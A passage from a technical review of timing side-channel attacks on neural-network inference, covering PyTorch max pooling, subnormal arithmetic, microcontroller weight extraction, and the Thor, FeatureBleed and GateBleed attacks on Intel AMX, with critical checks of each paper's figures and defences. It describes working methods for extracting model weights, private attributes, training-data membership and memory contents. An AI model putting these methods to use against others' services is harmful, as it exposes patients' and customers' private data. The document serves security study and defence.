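An earlier version of the study, *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks* (Shukla, Alam and colleagues, 2022), used a weaker test. The researchers compared the median times of two classes in each of several separate runs. They counted a pair as distinguishable if the same class was slower in at least half the runs plus two. With 20 runs, the threshold is 12, and two identical classes would reach it about half the time by chance, so the 50% benchmark makes more sense for this test than for the later one.

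### The Xeon and the i7

One machine had a four-core Skylake Xeon, and the other had an i7-4790, an older Haswell desktop processor. Each had 16 GB of memory. Besides CIFAR-10, the researchers used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and therefore 4,950 pairs of classes. The table gives the number of distinguishable pairs for the small custom network.

| Dataset and test | Xeon | i7 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, t-test (of 45) | 42 | 37 |
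| CIFAR-100, t-test (of 4,950) | 4,222 | 3,265 |
| CIFAR-10, earlier median test (of 45) | 43 | 41 |
| CIFAR-100, earlier median test (of 4,950) | 4,767 | 4,273 |

The leak appears on both processors, which makes sense because the "if" statement is in PyTorch's source code. The Xeon has the higher count in every row, but the size of the difference depends on the test used. On CIFAR-100, the difference is 957 pairs with one test and 494 with the other.

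The count may be lower on the i7 because the timing gaps between classes are smaller on that chip or because the measurements are noisier. If the gaps were identical and the noise twice as large, every t value would halve and many pairs would fall below 4.5, but more measurements would bring them back above it. Separating the two causes would require the gap and the standard deviation for each pair on each machine, which the published counts combine. With only one machine of each kind, the operating system or the load on the machine could also explain the difference.

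Shukla and colleagues also tested five standard networks and report that most pairs were distinguishable on both machines. They show the i7 results for these networks only in a chart. For the Xeon they give percentages, which the table below converts to numbers of pairs. The last column is for networks trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that the model reveals less about any single training record.

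| Network on the Xeon | CIFAR-10 (of 45) | CIFAR-100 (of 4,950) | CIFAR-10, private training (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom network | 42 | 4,222 | 42 |
| AlexNet | 29 | 3,222 | 33 |
| SqueezeNet | 29 | 3,658 | 36 |
| DenseNet-121 | 33 | 3,516 | 31 |
| ResNet-50 | 25 | 4,280 | 43 |
| VGG-19 | 34 | 2,737 | 38 |

ResNet-50 has the lowest count on CIFAR-10 and the highest on CIFAR-100. With private training, its CIFAR-10 count rises from 25 to 43 on the same processor and architecture. That increase of 18 pairs is far larger than the difference of five between the Xeon and the i7. Shukla and colleagues attribute the variation between networks to timing noise from the other layers. Only one of ResNet-50's roughly fifty layers is max-pooling, so the other layers may well have affected the count more than pooling did.

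Training can affect the timing. In another experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise classes from the custom network's timings, then retrained the network with 1,000 additional images. The classifier's accuracy on those images fell from 99% to 82%, which the researchers interpret as a way to detect training data. The drop also suggests that a timing profile can become outdated when the owner retrains the model, even if the hardware and image size stay the same.

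The study did not include the most direct test of processor dependence, which would be to train the classifier on timings from the Xeon and use it on timings from the i7. Even equal counts of distinguishable pairs would not settle the question, because the pairs could differ between the machines, or the order of the classes from fastest to slowest could change.

### Where the clock ran

Shukla and colleagues describe a cloud service with many customers, one of whom wants to know what another has sent. They assume this customer can monitor the execution time. For the main results, they measured time inside the model's own code. A listing in the 2022 version shows one time reading before the first layer and another after the last. In the instructions for the published code, the researchers also assume an observer who collects the timings "from inside the victim's code itself". The commands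 for counting distinguishable pairs tie the program to a single processor core. These timings include no network delay, so they correspond to t_proc alone in the response-time model.

An observer learns nothing from this leak by timing their own requests, because the service already returns the class of every image they send. They need to time someone else's request, so the researchers gave the observer a login on the server and a program that watches the list of running processes. The program times the other customer's process from when it appears until it ends. This observer is co-resident because the measurement happens on the server, even if they log in from far away.

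In this setting, the measured process shared one logical core with three others that were classifying random images. The observer could still distinguish 38 of the 45 pairs of classes. A small neural network trained on the timings identified the right class out of ten 91% of the time with four processes and 83% with eight. With the clock inside the model's code and no other processes, it had been right 99.35% of the time.

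These accuracies are for large batches of images, all of the same class. In the 99.35% experiment, each guess used 100 images timed 500 times each, or 50,000 inferences. With four processes, the other customer ran the same image 1,000 times in a row. The researchers argue that a clinic might send many scans of one kind together, but acknowledge that the attack works only when all the inputs belong to one class. The classifier may also have learned to recognise particular images. It was trained and tested on 1,000 sets of 100 images per class, and CIFAR-10 has only 6,000 images per class, so the sets must have shared many images.

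The researchers suggest that an observer could force the model to run again by blocking the server's replies, so that the customer's computer resends the image. They did not test this. TCP, the protocol they have in mind, discards duplicate packets before they reach the application, so the model would run again only if the customer's software submitted a new request.

An on-path observer would be a more realistic threat. On an otherwise idle machine, the plotted times for all ten classes lie between about 0.66 and 0.82 milliseconds, so any two classes' mean times differ by less than 160 microseconds. A gap near that limit would be detectable despite the 15 microseconds of noise that Kalyanapu and colleagues measured over a single-hop connection. But times also vary between images in the same class and overlap across classes, so even a perfect measurement of one image's time might point to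 the wrong class.

### The fix and its cost

To remove the leak, Shukla and colleagues rewrote the "if" statement so that the code stores a value after every comparison. The new code puts the current value and the largest so far into a two-element array and uses the result of the comparison to pick which one to store. Every window of nine values then takes nine stores, whatever order the values are in.

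With this change, the accuracy of the classifier trained on timings fell from 99.35% to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Timings of the two pooling layers had distinguished 43 and 40 of the 45 pairs of classes, and these counts fell to 7 and 14. The researchers consider this a success because both counts are below half of the total, but the remaining pairs are still distinguishable by their own threshold of 4.5. They warn that other operations remain vulnerable and that the fix only reduces the opportunities for attack.

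The paper calls the added time slight, at one to two milliseconds per inference, without naming the network. An extra millisecond would more than double the run time of the custom network, which takes about 0.7 milliseconds, but would hardly matter for a network that takes half a second.

The replacement code also behaves slightly differently from the original. When two values tie for the largest, the original keeps the position of the first and the replacement keeps that of the last. The original also passes on a "not a number" value (the sign of a failed calculation), while the replacement can overwrite it with the next ordinary value. Neither difference affects a working classifier's predictions, but PyTorch's developers would probably have to resolve both before adopting the code.

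The researchers reported the problem to Meta in January 2022. A month later, Meta replied that the issue was valid and the team might make changes, but that the report "falls below the bar for a monetary reward". It is unclear whether PyTorch has since changed the function that the researchers tested. A copy of PyTorch's code from March 2026, on a page titled *cpu_adaptive_max_pool2d Class*, still has the same kind of "if" statement in a related function, adaptive max pooling.

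PyTorch also has a second version of max pooling, for images stored in a different order in memory. The change *add channels last for MaxPool2d (#48917)* introduced it, apparently before the study. This version uses vector instructions, which process several values at once. Such code usually selects the larger value without a branch, so it may avoid the leak. Shukla and colleagues did not report separate timings for it.

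## Arithmetic that runs faster on zeros and special values

Rewriting a branch, as Shukla and colleagues did for max pooling, removes a timing leak only if every remaining instruction takes the same time whatever numbers it works on. On many chips, multiplication time varies with the numbers. It can depend on whether a number is zero or extremely small, or even on its individual digits, and the program's code doesn't show this.

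### Numbers very close to zero

A computer stores a fractional number in floating-point form, as a sign, a power of two and a mantissa between 1 and 2 that holds the significant digits. Numbers in this form are called normal, and the smallest positive one in the usual 32-bit format is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. Nonzero numbers closer to zero, called subnormal, have a special encoding that many processors handle slowly. In *On Subnormal Floating Point and Abnormal Timing* (2015), Andrysco, Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that multiplying two normal numbers on an Intel Core i7 took 4 cycles, while multiplying by a subnormal number took over 200. The slowdown also occurred when multiplying two normal numbers gave a subnormal result.

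An observer who chooses a model's inputs can use this slowdown to find a first-layer weight, with the same kind of threshold search that Spielman and colleagues used on the exponential function. The multiplication slows down when the input times the weight drops below 2⁻¹²⁶. If the slowdown starts just below an input of 2⁻¹²⁴, the weight is 0.25. *BlackJack* (2023), which outlines this method, gives 124 cycles for the slow case and 10 for the fast one. Gongye, Fei and Wahl used such timings in 2020 to recover every weight and bias of networks made of fully connected layers (*Reverse-Engineering Deep Neural Networks Using Floating-Point Timing Side-Channels*). The model has to accept inputs as small as 10⁻³⁸, so the search would not work on a classifier that takes only whole-number pixel values.

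Intel processors have two settings that treat subnormal numbers as zero, and turning both on removed the slowdown on every processor Andrysco and colleagues tested. These settings may not be enough, because in *On the effectiveness of mitigations against floating-point timing channels*, Kohlbrenner and Shacham identified other values that make an operation faster or slower, and the timing behaviour differed between processors. A more thorough defence is to avoid floating-point instructions. Andrysco and colleagues wrote a library that uses only integer instructions they believed to be constant-time. With this library, a multiplication took 43 cycles on a Core i7, about ten times as long as an ordinary one.

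### Software arithmetic on microcontrollers

Small microcontrollers often have no floating-point circuit, so a software routine breaks each multiplication into many integer steps. The number of steps can depend on the digits of the two numbers. *Leaky Nets* (Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan, 2021) used this variation to recover whole models from three such chips: an 8-bit ATmega328P, an Arm Cortex-M0+ and a custom RISC-V chip.

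On the ATmega328P, multiplication time depended on the mantissas of the two numbers, not their exponents. The researchers timed 128 input mantissas against each of the 128 possible weight mantissas, and each weight mantissa produced a unique pattern of times. To identify an unknown weight's mantissa, they compared its times with these patterns and chose the closest match.

To find each weight's power of two, they used ReLU, which took longer for negative values than for positive ones. They set all of a neuron's inputs to zero except one, raised that one from 0 to 255 and noted where the sum changed sign. In one example, the bias was −50.9 and the sign changed at 196, so the weight was about 50.9 / 196, or 0.26. An observer doesn't know the bias, but the crossing points of different weights give their ratios. The unknown overall scale doesn't affect which class gets the highest score. On a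 two-layer network for handwritten digits, the method recovered every floating-point weight and bias with an error below 1%. It recovered networks with whole-number or ±1 weights exactly.

The observer needed physical access to the chip. Maji and colleagues put a small resistor in its power supply, recorded the current with an oscilloscope and read from the trace how long each operation took. They had to choose the inputs to recover a model, but they could recover someone else's input just by watching if they already had timings from the same type of chip. They reconstructed photographs exactly on the ATmega328P, but the same method was difficult on the other two chips, where converting pixels to floating-point numbers took nearly or exactly the same time for every value.

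Their main defence stores all the weights in a layer with the same power of two, which turns floating-point multiplication into whole-number arithmetic with a fixed run time. On the ATmega328P, this doubled the time of a multiplication to 300 cycles, but additions became simpler, so a run of 25 multiplications and additions took only 25% longer. On the other two chips, which can multiply 32-bit whole numbers in one cycle, the same run became several times faster.

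Nakai, Suzuki and Fujino (2021), in *Timing Black-Box Attacks*, used the time of ReLU to create adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Their simulations suggested that switching on more neurons makes errors more likely. On their Arm Cortex-M4 board, ReLU took two cycles longer for a neuron that was switched on. They therefore made each pixel slightly brighter and then slightly darker, timed both versions and kept the one that took longer to process.

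The attack required a device that accepted the attacker's images, and a computer timed the device over a serial cable. The device returned only a label, without probabilities. Across 1,000 handwritten digits, the average change needed to fool the classifier was 0.16, where 1 is the full range of a pixel, compared with 0.35 for random noise. An attack with changes of 0.15 took 4,704 queries, two for each of 784 pixels at each of three strengths. On a second board with a Cortex-M7, the averages for small colour photographs were 0.26 for the attack and 0.44 for random noise.

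It is unclear how this worked with so few measurements. Two cycles on the Cortex-M4 last 17 nanoseconds, while the researchers' figures imply that a whole inference takes about 0.2 seconds. Changing a single pixel probably switches only a few neurons, and the serial connection adds jitter that Nakai and colleagues do not report. But the attack did no better than random noise after they added two idle instructions to the faster path, which suggests that it had relied on ReLU's timing. The fix added at most two microseconds, or 0.001% of the run time. The attack also failed on a small Nvidia GPU and on a Google Edge TPU, an accelerator chip for neural networks. The researchers think this is because both process many neurons at once.

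### How zeros shorten a computation

Larger chips can also benefit from treating zeros differently, because multiplying by zero is wasted work. ReLU turns every negative value into a zero, and *SkipLane* (2026) reports that in image networks, 50% to 85% of a layer's outputs are often zero after ReLU.

Suppose a layer has six neurons and the next layer has 100. Each of the six outputs takes 100 multiplications, one for each neuron in the next layer. A simple accelerator does one multiplication per cycle and skips zeros without using any cycles.

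| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Before ReLU | 0.9, −1.2, 0.3, −0.4, 1.1, 0.6 | −0.2, −1.5, 0.7, −0.3, −0.8, 0.5 |
| After ReLU | 0.9, 0, 0.3, 0, 1.1, 0.6 | 0, 0, 0.7, 0, 0, 0.5 |
| Zeros | 2 | 4 |
| Cycles without skipping | 600 | 600 |
| Cycles with skipping | 400 | 200 |

In general, if a layer passes N values to M neurons, a share s of the values are zero and P multipliers work in parallel, the time in cycles is

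T = (1 − s) × N × M / P

With 1,000 values and 1,000 neurons, one percentage point more zeros saves 10,000 cycles on a single multiplier but only ten on a thousand.

Real accelerators may not save this much time. In the design in *FPGA Co-Design for Efficient N:M Sparse and Quantized Model Inference* (2025), each unit checks on every cycle whether the weight is zero and leaves out the multiplication if it is. The zero still takes a cycle, so within each unit this saves energy but not time. Skipping zeros can even make a chip slower. When the engine in *SkipLane* first skipped zeros, an image with half its pixels at zero took 2.7 times as long as one without zeros, because partial results arrived at different times and the engine had to merge them in memory. We therefore can't determine which of two inputs is faster, or by how much, from their numbers of zeros alone.

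### Thor and the zeros in a network's weights

Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), the matrix unit in recent Intel server processors, multiplies small blocks of numbers called tiles. In *THOR*, Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found that AMX runs faster when the tiles contain more zeros. On a Xeon Gold 5420+, a program with 1,000 AMX multiplications took 54,005 cycles on average when the tiles contained no zeros, 45,953 when half the values were zero and 38,747 when all of them were. The gap between no zeros and all zeros is 15,258 cycles, or about 15 per multiplication. They also confirmed that AMX does not have the floating-point leak that Gongye and colleagues used.

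The Thor attack uses the effect to find out which of a network's weights are zero. The observer sends the model a random list of 64 inputs, some zero and some not, and then a second list with the zeros and non-zeros swapped. A non-zero input adds time only if it is multiplied by a non-zero weight, so the slower list probably has more non-zero inputs paired with non-zero weights. If the two times differ by more than a threshold, the observer goes through the slower list and adds one point to each position's "zero" or "non-zero" score, depending on the input there. After many rounds, the "non-zero" score is clearly higher at positions where the weight is non-zero, and the two scores are about equal where it is zero.

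The method was right for 60% of the 64 weights after five minutes and for all of them after 50 minutes. Dizani and colleagues report the duration but not the number of queries. The target network had a single layer, and the attack shows only which weights are zero, not the values of the others.

The observer's program ran on the same server as the model, without special privileges and possibly on a different core. It sent inputs to the model like any customer and timed the replies. The paper describes no test over a network or with other users' requests on the server. A remote attack would probably be far slower. If the 15,258 cycles are spread evenly over 64 inputs, each input accounts for about 240 cycles, close to the 200-cycle gap that would take nearly half a million measurements to detect over a single-hop connection.

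### FeatureBleed and features fetched by the server

Many services add information to a request before the model sees it. A customer might send only a patient's identifier, and the server looks up the medical record and returns a prediction without showing the customer the record. In *FeatureBleed*, Asher, Dizani and colleagues (2026) asked whether the response time reveals what the server looked up. They reasoned that different records lead to different numbers of zeros inside the network, and that the hardware runs faster when there are more zeros. In one example, patients with one surgical procedure produced 4% more zeros than patients with another, and their predictions took less time.

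The observer first collects response times for records whose private values they know and trains a classifier to predict those values from the times. They then query the service about the target and apply the classifier to the response time. The researchers tested three datasets: hospital records (Texas-100X), CT images of organs (OrganAMNIST) and census data (Census-19). For the hospital records, they compared Intel's ordinary vector instructions (AVX), AMX and an Nvidia A100 GPU.

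| Private attribute in Texas-100X | AVX | AMX | A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical procedure (10 classes) | 60.98% | 61.06% | 70.30% |
| Sex | 58.19% | 61.63% | 66.25% |
| Ethnicity | 74.57% | 74.86% | 80.07% |
| Race | 23.15% | 20.89% | 43.57% |
| Source of admission | 41.40% | 43.77% | 50.87% |

Average accuracy was 25.09% for the 11 organs and 45.24% for five kinds of marital status, where random guessing would give 9% and 20%.

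These accuracies don't show how much the timing contributed. The classifier also received the patient's non-sensitive data and the model's prediction, and Asher and colleagues do not report its accuracy without the response time. Accuracy was highest for caesarean sections, at 98.98%, but knowing a patient's sex and age already makes it much easier to guess whether they have had one. The accuracy for ethnicity is hard to judge without knowing how common the largest group is. AVX and AMX gave almost the same accuracy on most attributes, which would make sense if much of the information came from the other data.

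The paper also overstates its best result as an advantage of 98.87 percentage points over random guessing. With ten classes, random guessing is 10% accurate, so the paper's 98.98% accuracy is 88.98 points better. The higher figure comes from dividing 88.98 by 90, the largest possible improvement over random guessing.

In a separate test that gives a better idea of the timing itself, the researchers divided the timing gap by the standard deviation of the measurements for networks of different sizes. The ratio ranged from 0.01 for a network with 336 parameters to 4.78 for one with about a million, and accuracy rose from 50% to 99%. These accuracies are close to what the error formula for two known means gives for a single measurement. Size was not the only factor, since a network with 83,200 parameters had a ratio of 0.95, twice that of one with 264,704.

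Asher and colleagues say they made all measurements remotely, by timing the answers to their own requests. But they describe no network path, jitter or traffic from other users, and they don't say how many queries they sent for each target. The results therefore don't show that the attack works over a real network.

The attack might work over a quiet connection. The researchers report timing gaps of 20,000 to 30,000 cycles between attribute values, and as much as 40,000. With the 30,000 cycles of noise that Kalyanapu and colleagues measured on a single-hop connection, an observer would need 22 to 49 measurements to tell two known means apart with a 1% error rate. As with the image classes, repeating a query doesn't average out the variation between people who share an attribute value, so some guesses could still be wrong. The database lookup also takes a variable amount of time, which the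 researchers do not separate from the model's.

### Timing gaps compared across chips

These studies measured timing gaps over very different amounts of work, from one operation to a whole inference, so the gaps can't be used to rank the chips by how much they leak.

| Chip | What the observer compares | Timing gap in cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Core i7 | one multiplication, with or without a subnormal number | about 200 |
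| Arm Cortex-M4 | one ReLU, neuron on or off | 2 |
| Intel Xeon Gold 5420+ (AMX) | 1,000 multiplications, no zeros or all zeros | 15,258 |
| Intel Xeon with AMX, model not named | one inference, two values of a private attribute | 20,000–30,000, at most 40,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | matrix multiplication on different values | 10,000 on average |

Asher and colleagues don't give a figure for the gap on AVX. They say the A100's leak is weaker than AMX's because the GPU has to move data from outside the chip, but their accuracy was highest on the A100 for every attribute. They also suggest that accuracy is higher there because the GPU skips zeros more aggressively, which is hard to reconcile with a weaker leak.

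The A100 probably doesn't skip zeros in this way. Nvidia describes skipping on GPUs of this generation for matrices that a developer has compressed in advance, with two non-zero weights in each group of four. That pattern doesn't change with the input. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) reports that GPUs still drew power when multiplying by blocks of zeros, with no sign that the hardware stopped when it reached a zero. Power use depended mainly on how much the values changed from one row or column to the next.

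The evidence for skipping in AMX is stronger but not conclusive. Both teams found that the effect remained when they fixed the processor's frequency, which rules out the usual explanation that zeros save power and let the processor run at a higher clock speed. Asher and colleagues also point out that multiplying zeros takes less energy (12 nanojoules per operation instead of 15), but a circuit can use less energy on zeros without finishing sooner.

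Dizani and colleagues found that the timing differences were clearly measurable only when AMX had been idle for a while, although a unit that skips zeros should also do so when busy. They also saw signs that AMX has its own clock, which takes time to reach full speed, and how long it takes depends on the values. The zeros may therefore affect how quickly AMX speeds up rather than how many multiplications it does. (AMX is also slower after an idle period whatever the values, which is a separate leak.)

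### Defences and what they cost

If the effect depends on idle periods, an operator can prevent it by keeping AMX active. Dizani and colleagues recommend this and found that it increased power use by 2.59% to 12.33%. AMX stays in its fastest state, so performance doesn't drop unless the extra power makes the processor reach its limit and slow down. They also suggest random delays, but these slow every answer, and an observer can still detect the timing difference by averaging over more measurements.

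Asher and colleagues instead propose holding back every answer until the longest possible inference time has passed. On the hospital records, this made responses 7.24% slower on average across the three kinds of hardware. The chip does no extra computation while it waits, so the delay uses little extra energy. The defence works whether the timing difference comes from skipped zeros or from power management, as long as the operator bases the waiting time on the slowest case.

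They also considered switching off zero skipping, which they say would use 25% more energy per operation and double the inference time. The Thor measurements suggest a smaller slowdown on AMX, where 1,000 multiplications with no zeros took 39% longer than 1,000 with all zeros.

Intel confirmed the Thor findings after Dizani and colleagues reported them in May 2024. Intel and Nvidia also confirmed the FeatureBleed findings, but said they could not guarantee privacy against such attacks because the timing differences come from optimizations in their products. Both recommended software defences.

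## Power gating in Intel's matrix accelerator

AMX, the matrix unit that the Thor attack exploits, also leaks through power gating. The delay when the unit wakes depends on how long it has been idle rather than on the numbers in the matrices. Kalyanapu and colleagues named the leak GateBleed. Using a program on the same machine as a model, they could tell which parts of the model had just run and, less reliably, whether a sentence had been in its training data. Over a network, they instead used the leak to read bits from a server's memory.

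### Five speeds for one instruction

AMX is part of each core in Intel's fourth-, fifth- and sixth-generation Xeon server processors. It can multiply up to 1,024 pairs of 8-bit numbers per cycle and add the products, and a unit of that size uses power even when idle. To find out how the processor saves this power, the researchers ran one multiplication, waited, then timed a second one. As they lengthened the wait, the second multiplication's time rose in steps.

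| State | Time for one multiplication | At 2 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 50 cycles | 0.025 µs |
| Cold 1 | 600 cycles | 0.3 µs |
| Cold 2 | 6,000 cycles | 3 µs |
| Cold 3 | 9,000 cycles | 4.5 µs |
| Cold 4 | 20,000 cycles | 10 µs |

One multiplication returns the unit to the warm state, but cooling takes much longer. In *Exploiting Intel AMX Power Gating*, a shorter paper on the same leak, Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues (2025) waited about 20 milliseconds for the unit to reach the coldest state.

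The test machine was a Lenovo server with an Intel Xeon Gold 5420+. Kalyanapu and colleagues say on their project page that they expect any processor with AMX to work, but that fewer states appear under later versions of the Linux kernel.

### Ruling out other causes

Other processor features can also slow down an instruction after a pause, so the researchers tested them one at a time.

Hertzbleed, a 2022 attack, exploits the way processors change their clock speed to save power or stay within a limit. Some data makes the processor draw more power, so it lowers its clock speed and the program takes longer. Switching off Turbo Boost, which lets the clock run above its normal speed, stops Hertzbleed but did not affect the five AMX states. The states also remained when the researchers fixed the clock at various speeds between 800 MHz and 2 GHz, with a usable gap of 9,000 cycles even at 800 MHz.

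An idle core can enter sleep states, known as C-states, and needs time to wake from them. Sleep can change which AMX states appear, but it doesn't cause them. Disabling C-states left the AMX states unchanged. With C1E, a related setting that also lowers the core's voltage during light sleep, turned on and the core asleep between multiplications, the 20,000-cycle delay disappeared, but delays of about 3,000 and 9,000 cycles remained. When the core ran other instructions during the wait, all five AMX states appeared regardless of the sleep settings.

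Changing the numbers in the matrices didn't remove the states either. It caused only slight variation in the coldest states, the effect Dizani and colleagues used in Thor.

Prefetching, in which the processor loads data it expects a program to need, doesn't explain the delays. Even if a pause led to more cache misses, they wouldn't affect the slow instruction, which multiplies numbers already in AMX's own registers and doesn't use the cache.

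The power measurements support the researchers' explanation, power gating. They ran a program on every core, using AMX just often enough to hold the unit in one state. The processor drew 142.08 watts with the unit warm and 138.49 watts with it in the coldest state, and the power fell in steps between the two. Intel had not documented any such mechanism, so power gating is a well-supported inference. The researchers say Intel confirmed their findings. They also report that a firmware update removed some of the states, which would make sense if power management causes them.

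### What early exits and experts reveal

The delay reveals something about a model only if the model's use of AMX depends on a secret. Two common ways of saving computation create this dependence.

A multi-exit network has small classifiers, called exits, after some of its layers. Each exit computes a probability for every possible answer. If the highest probability passes a threshold, such as 0.9, the network returns that answer and skips the remaining layers. An early exit therefore shows that the model was confident. Because models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data, it is also evidence that the input was in that data. *Weaponizing the Exit* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier studies that used exit times to infer an input's class, or whether someone had altered the input to fool the model.

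A mixture-of-experts model contains several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks one or a few of them for each token. If the experts differ in size, the run time can reveal which one the router picked. That choice depends on the input, and it can also indicate whether the input was in the training data if the router tends to send training examples to a particular expert.

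The usual defence is padding, which adds dummy instructions after an early exit until the full network would have finished. The equivalent for a mixture-of-experts model is to run every expert and discard the results the model wouldn't normally use. For a model that normally uses 2 of 16 experts, Kalyanapu and colleagues estimate this would take up to eight times as long.

### Why padding fails on a shared core

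Padding doesn't stop GateBleed because the observer times its own code instead of the model. The observer runs a program on the same core as the model, and the operating system alternates between the two. On each of its turns, the program times one AMX multiplication, which is fast if the model has used AMX recently and slow if it hasn't.

Suppose a model with 24 layers can exit after the twelfth, and padding fills the remaining time with instructions that do nothing.

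| | Layers 1–12 | Rest of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Full run: what the model does | AMX multiplications | AMX multiplications |
| Full run: observer's multiplication | fast | fast |
| Early exit: what the model does | AMX multiplications | dummy instructions |
| Early exit: observer's multiplication | fast | slow |

Both runs take equally long, so timing the model's answers would reveal nothing. But the dummy instructions don't use AMX, so the unit powers down while they run.

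The observer's own multiplications also warm the unit, so it needs time to cool between measurements and may not get very cold in a short run. With a small image classifier, the observer's multiplication took over 4,000 cycles longer in one case than in the other. That is well short of the 20,000 cycles for the coldest state, but still easy to measure on the same machine.

Padding might work if the dummy instructions were AMX multiplications. The researchers suggest that compilers could insert these into the shorter path, but they don't report testing this.

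The observer also has to share a core with the model, since each core has its own AMX unit. The observer needs no special privileges and doesn't need to see the model's answers or probabilities, so hiding those from customers doesn't help prevent the leak.

### Results on small models

The researchers built their own models for the tests. The image classifier had six layers, recognised handwritten digits and could exit after the second layer. The early-exit transformer had 24 layers and could exit after the twelfth. The mixture-of-experts model had one expert with 24 layers and another with 10 to 22. Its training set had 784 English sentences and its test set had 300.

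| What the observer inferred | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Early exit, image classifier | 99.72% |
| Early exit, transformer | 100% |
| Membership in the training data, transformer | 81% |
| Expert, layer gap of 8 or more | 100% |
| Expert, layer gap of 7 | 98% |
| Expert, layer gap of 6 | 96% |
| Expert, layer gap of 5 | 90% |
| Expert, layer gap of 4 | 82% |
| Expert, layer gap of 3 | 69% |
| Expert, layer gap of 2 | 46% |

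For the image classifier, the observer set the threshold halfway between the mean times for early exits and full runs. Over 20,000 trials, this identified 99.99% of early exits and mistook 0.54% of full runs for early exits. The AUC fell from 1.0 when the exit skipped four layers to 0.85 when it skipped two.

The number of skipped layers matters for experts too. With a layer gap of 2, the observer did slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so the leak had disappeared. The researchers compare their model to Mixtral, an open mixture-of-experts model, but Mixtral's experts are all the same size, and this method can't tell two experts apart if they keep AMX busy for equally long. This limits what the test shows about current models.

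The 81% accuracy for membership reflects the model's behaviour more than the timing. The observer detected the transformer's early exits perfectly, so the errors must come from training sentences that didn't exit early and other sentences that did. The test identified 78% of training sentences correctly and wrongly flagged 16% of the others. If only one candidate sentence in a hundred came from the training data, about 95% of the flagged sentences would be false alarms. A model with 24 layers can memorize much of a training set of 784 sentences, which probably makes its confidence a better guide to membership than it would be in a model trained on far more data.

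The 2026 follow-up article by Kalyanapu and colleagues attributes the 81% to the mixture-of-experts model, in which training sentences tended to go to the smaller expert. The 2025 paper and the project page instead attribute it to the early-exit transformer, which is probably right, because the published code includes a membership attack on that model. A table in the follow-up also describes the target as a language model with billions of parameters, but with the layer sizes in the 2025 paper, 24 layers contain about 9.4 million parameters, plus those in the table that turns words into numbers.

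The image classifier results have a similar problem. The follow-up reports 99% accuracy for membership, and the 2025 abstract suggests the same, but the detailed results in the 2025 paper give 99.72% for detecting early exits. The two accuracies would be nearly equal only if almost all training images exited early and almost no others did. That is unlikely for handwritten digits, because a good classifier also assigns high confidence to most new ones.

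To find out whether real software could leak this way, the researchers searched machine learning libraries for code that determines whether a matrix multiplication runs. They list 20 examples, including code for Mixtral and several multi-exit networks. According to the follow-up article, such code is necessary for an attack but not sufficient.

### Memory bits over a production network

The network test used a covert channel, which sends information through a side effect not designed for communication. The side effect here was the state of the AMX unit, and the information came from the server's memory.

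The test extends NetSpectre, a remote version of the Spectre attack from 2019. Processors often run instructions before it is clear whether the program needs them. If it doesn't, the processor discards the results, but the instructions may already have changed the state of the hardware. In Spectre, an attacker gets a program to handle secret data in these unneeded instructions and then measures the change. NetSpectre used the power gating of Intel's vector unit, whose AVX-512 instructions take about 150 cycles longer when the unit is cold. Kalyanapu and colleagues used AMX instead.

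The noise of about 30,000 cycles was measured with a desktop computer connected to the server through one Ethernet hop. The connection ran over a production network that carried tens of terabytes a day and was not isolated from other users' traffic.

With AMX, the researchers read memory at 0.07 bits per second, or about two minutes per byte. With AVX-512, the response times for zeros and ones still overlapped completely after 1,000 trials per bit. The researchers also tried Hertzbleed but could not read any bits reliably with it.

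Each AMX bit needed about 500 trials for 99% confidence. That is about ten times the 49 measurements that the simple error formula gives for a 20,000-cycle gap, perhaps because the processor did not run the secret-dependent instruction in every trial. The 500 trials took 15 seconds, or 30 milliseconds each, and the observer spent 20 of those milliseconds waiting for the unit to cool.

The two 2025 papers give different rates for NetSpectre. The shorter paper reports 0.0002 bits per second on this network, which makes AMX 350 times faster. The main paper reports a millionth of a bit per second, which makes AMX 70,000 times faster. The shorter paper's figure is more plausible, because at the 700,000 trials per bit it reports for NetSpectre, each trial would take about seven milliseconds, compared with 1.4 seconds at the main paper's rate. Neither ratio means much for a channel that got more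 than half the bits of a test byte wrong.

The researchers only simulated the attack on noisier networks, by adding normally distributed noise to their measurements. Real network delays, by contrast, have long tails and can drift.

The attack also requires a server program with a flaw that lets a secret value determine whether an AMX instruction runs during a wrong guess by the processor. The researchers wrote such a program for the test, and they say in the shorter paper that no one had yet found one in real use.

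Other requests to the server would also interfere, because a single AMX multiplication warms the unit again. If requests that use AMX arrive at a core at random, an average of 100 times a second, only about one in seven 20-millisecond waits would pass without such a request. A busy model server could therefore hide this signal even if the network added no jitter.

The AMX states can also magnify much smaller timing gaps. Suppose a program leaves the unit idle until just before it would drop from the 9,000-cycle state to the 20,000-cycle state. If a cache miss then delays the next multiplication by 200 cycles, the unit drops and the multiplication takes 11,000 cycles, or 5.5 microseconds, longer. That difference would be visible even in web browsers, which round their clocks to about five microseconds to hide small gaps. But web pages can't currently use AMX, and a remote observer can't time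 requests to within 200 cycles when the network adds 30,000 cycles of noise.

### The claim of remote membership inference

The 2025 paper claims that GateBleed makes remote membership inference possible, although the network test did not involve a machine learning model. The claim is based on run times for a whole transformer inference, which differed by about 500,000 cycles between sentences from the training data and other sentences.

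At 2 GHz, 500,000 cycles last 250 microseconds, about 17 times the standard deviation of the noise on the test network. If a model's response times differ by this much, an observer who can query the model over such a network could detect the gap with very few requests. But power gating probably isn't the main cause of the gap. Waking the unit from its coldest state takes 20,000 cycles, so it would have to happen 25 times to add up to 500,000, and a model that multiplies continuously wakes the unit only once. An early exit that skips half the layers is a more likely cause. Padding removes that difference, and GateBleed's main advantage is supposed to be that it works despite padding.

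The project page describes the experiment on whole transformer inferences differently. According to the page, the run time depends on whether AMX was warm or cold at the start, not on whether the sentence was in the training data. It labels only two of the published experiments, the covert channel and the memory attack, as remote. In their conference slides, Kalyanapu and colleagues describe the attacker in all the machine learning attacks as local and co-resident.

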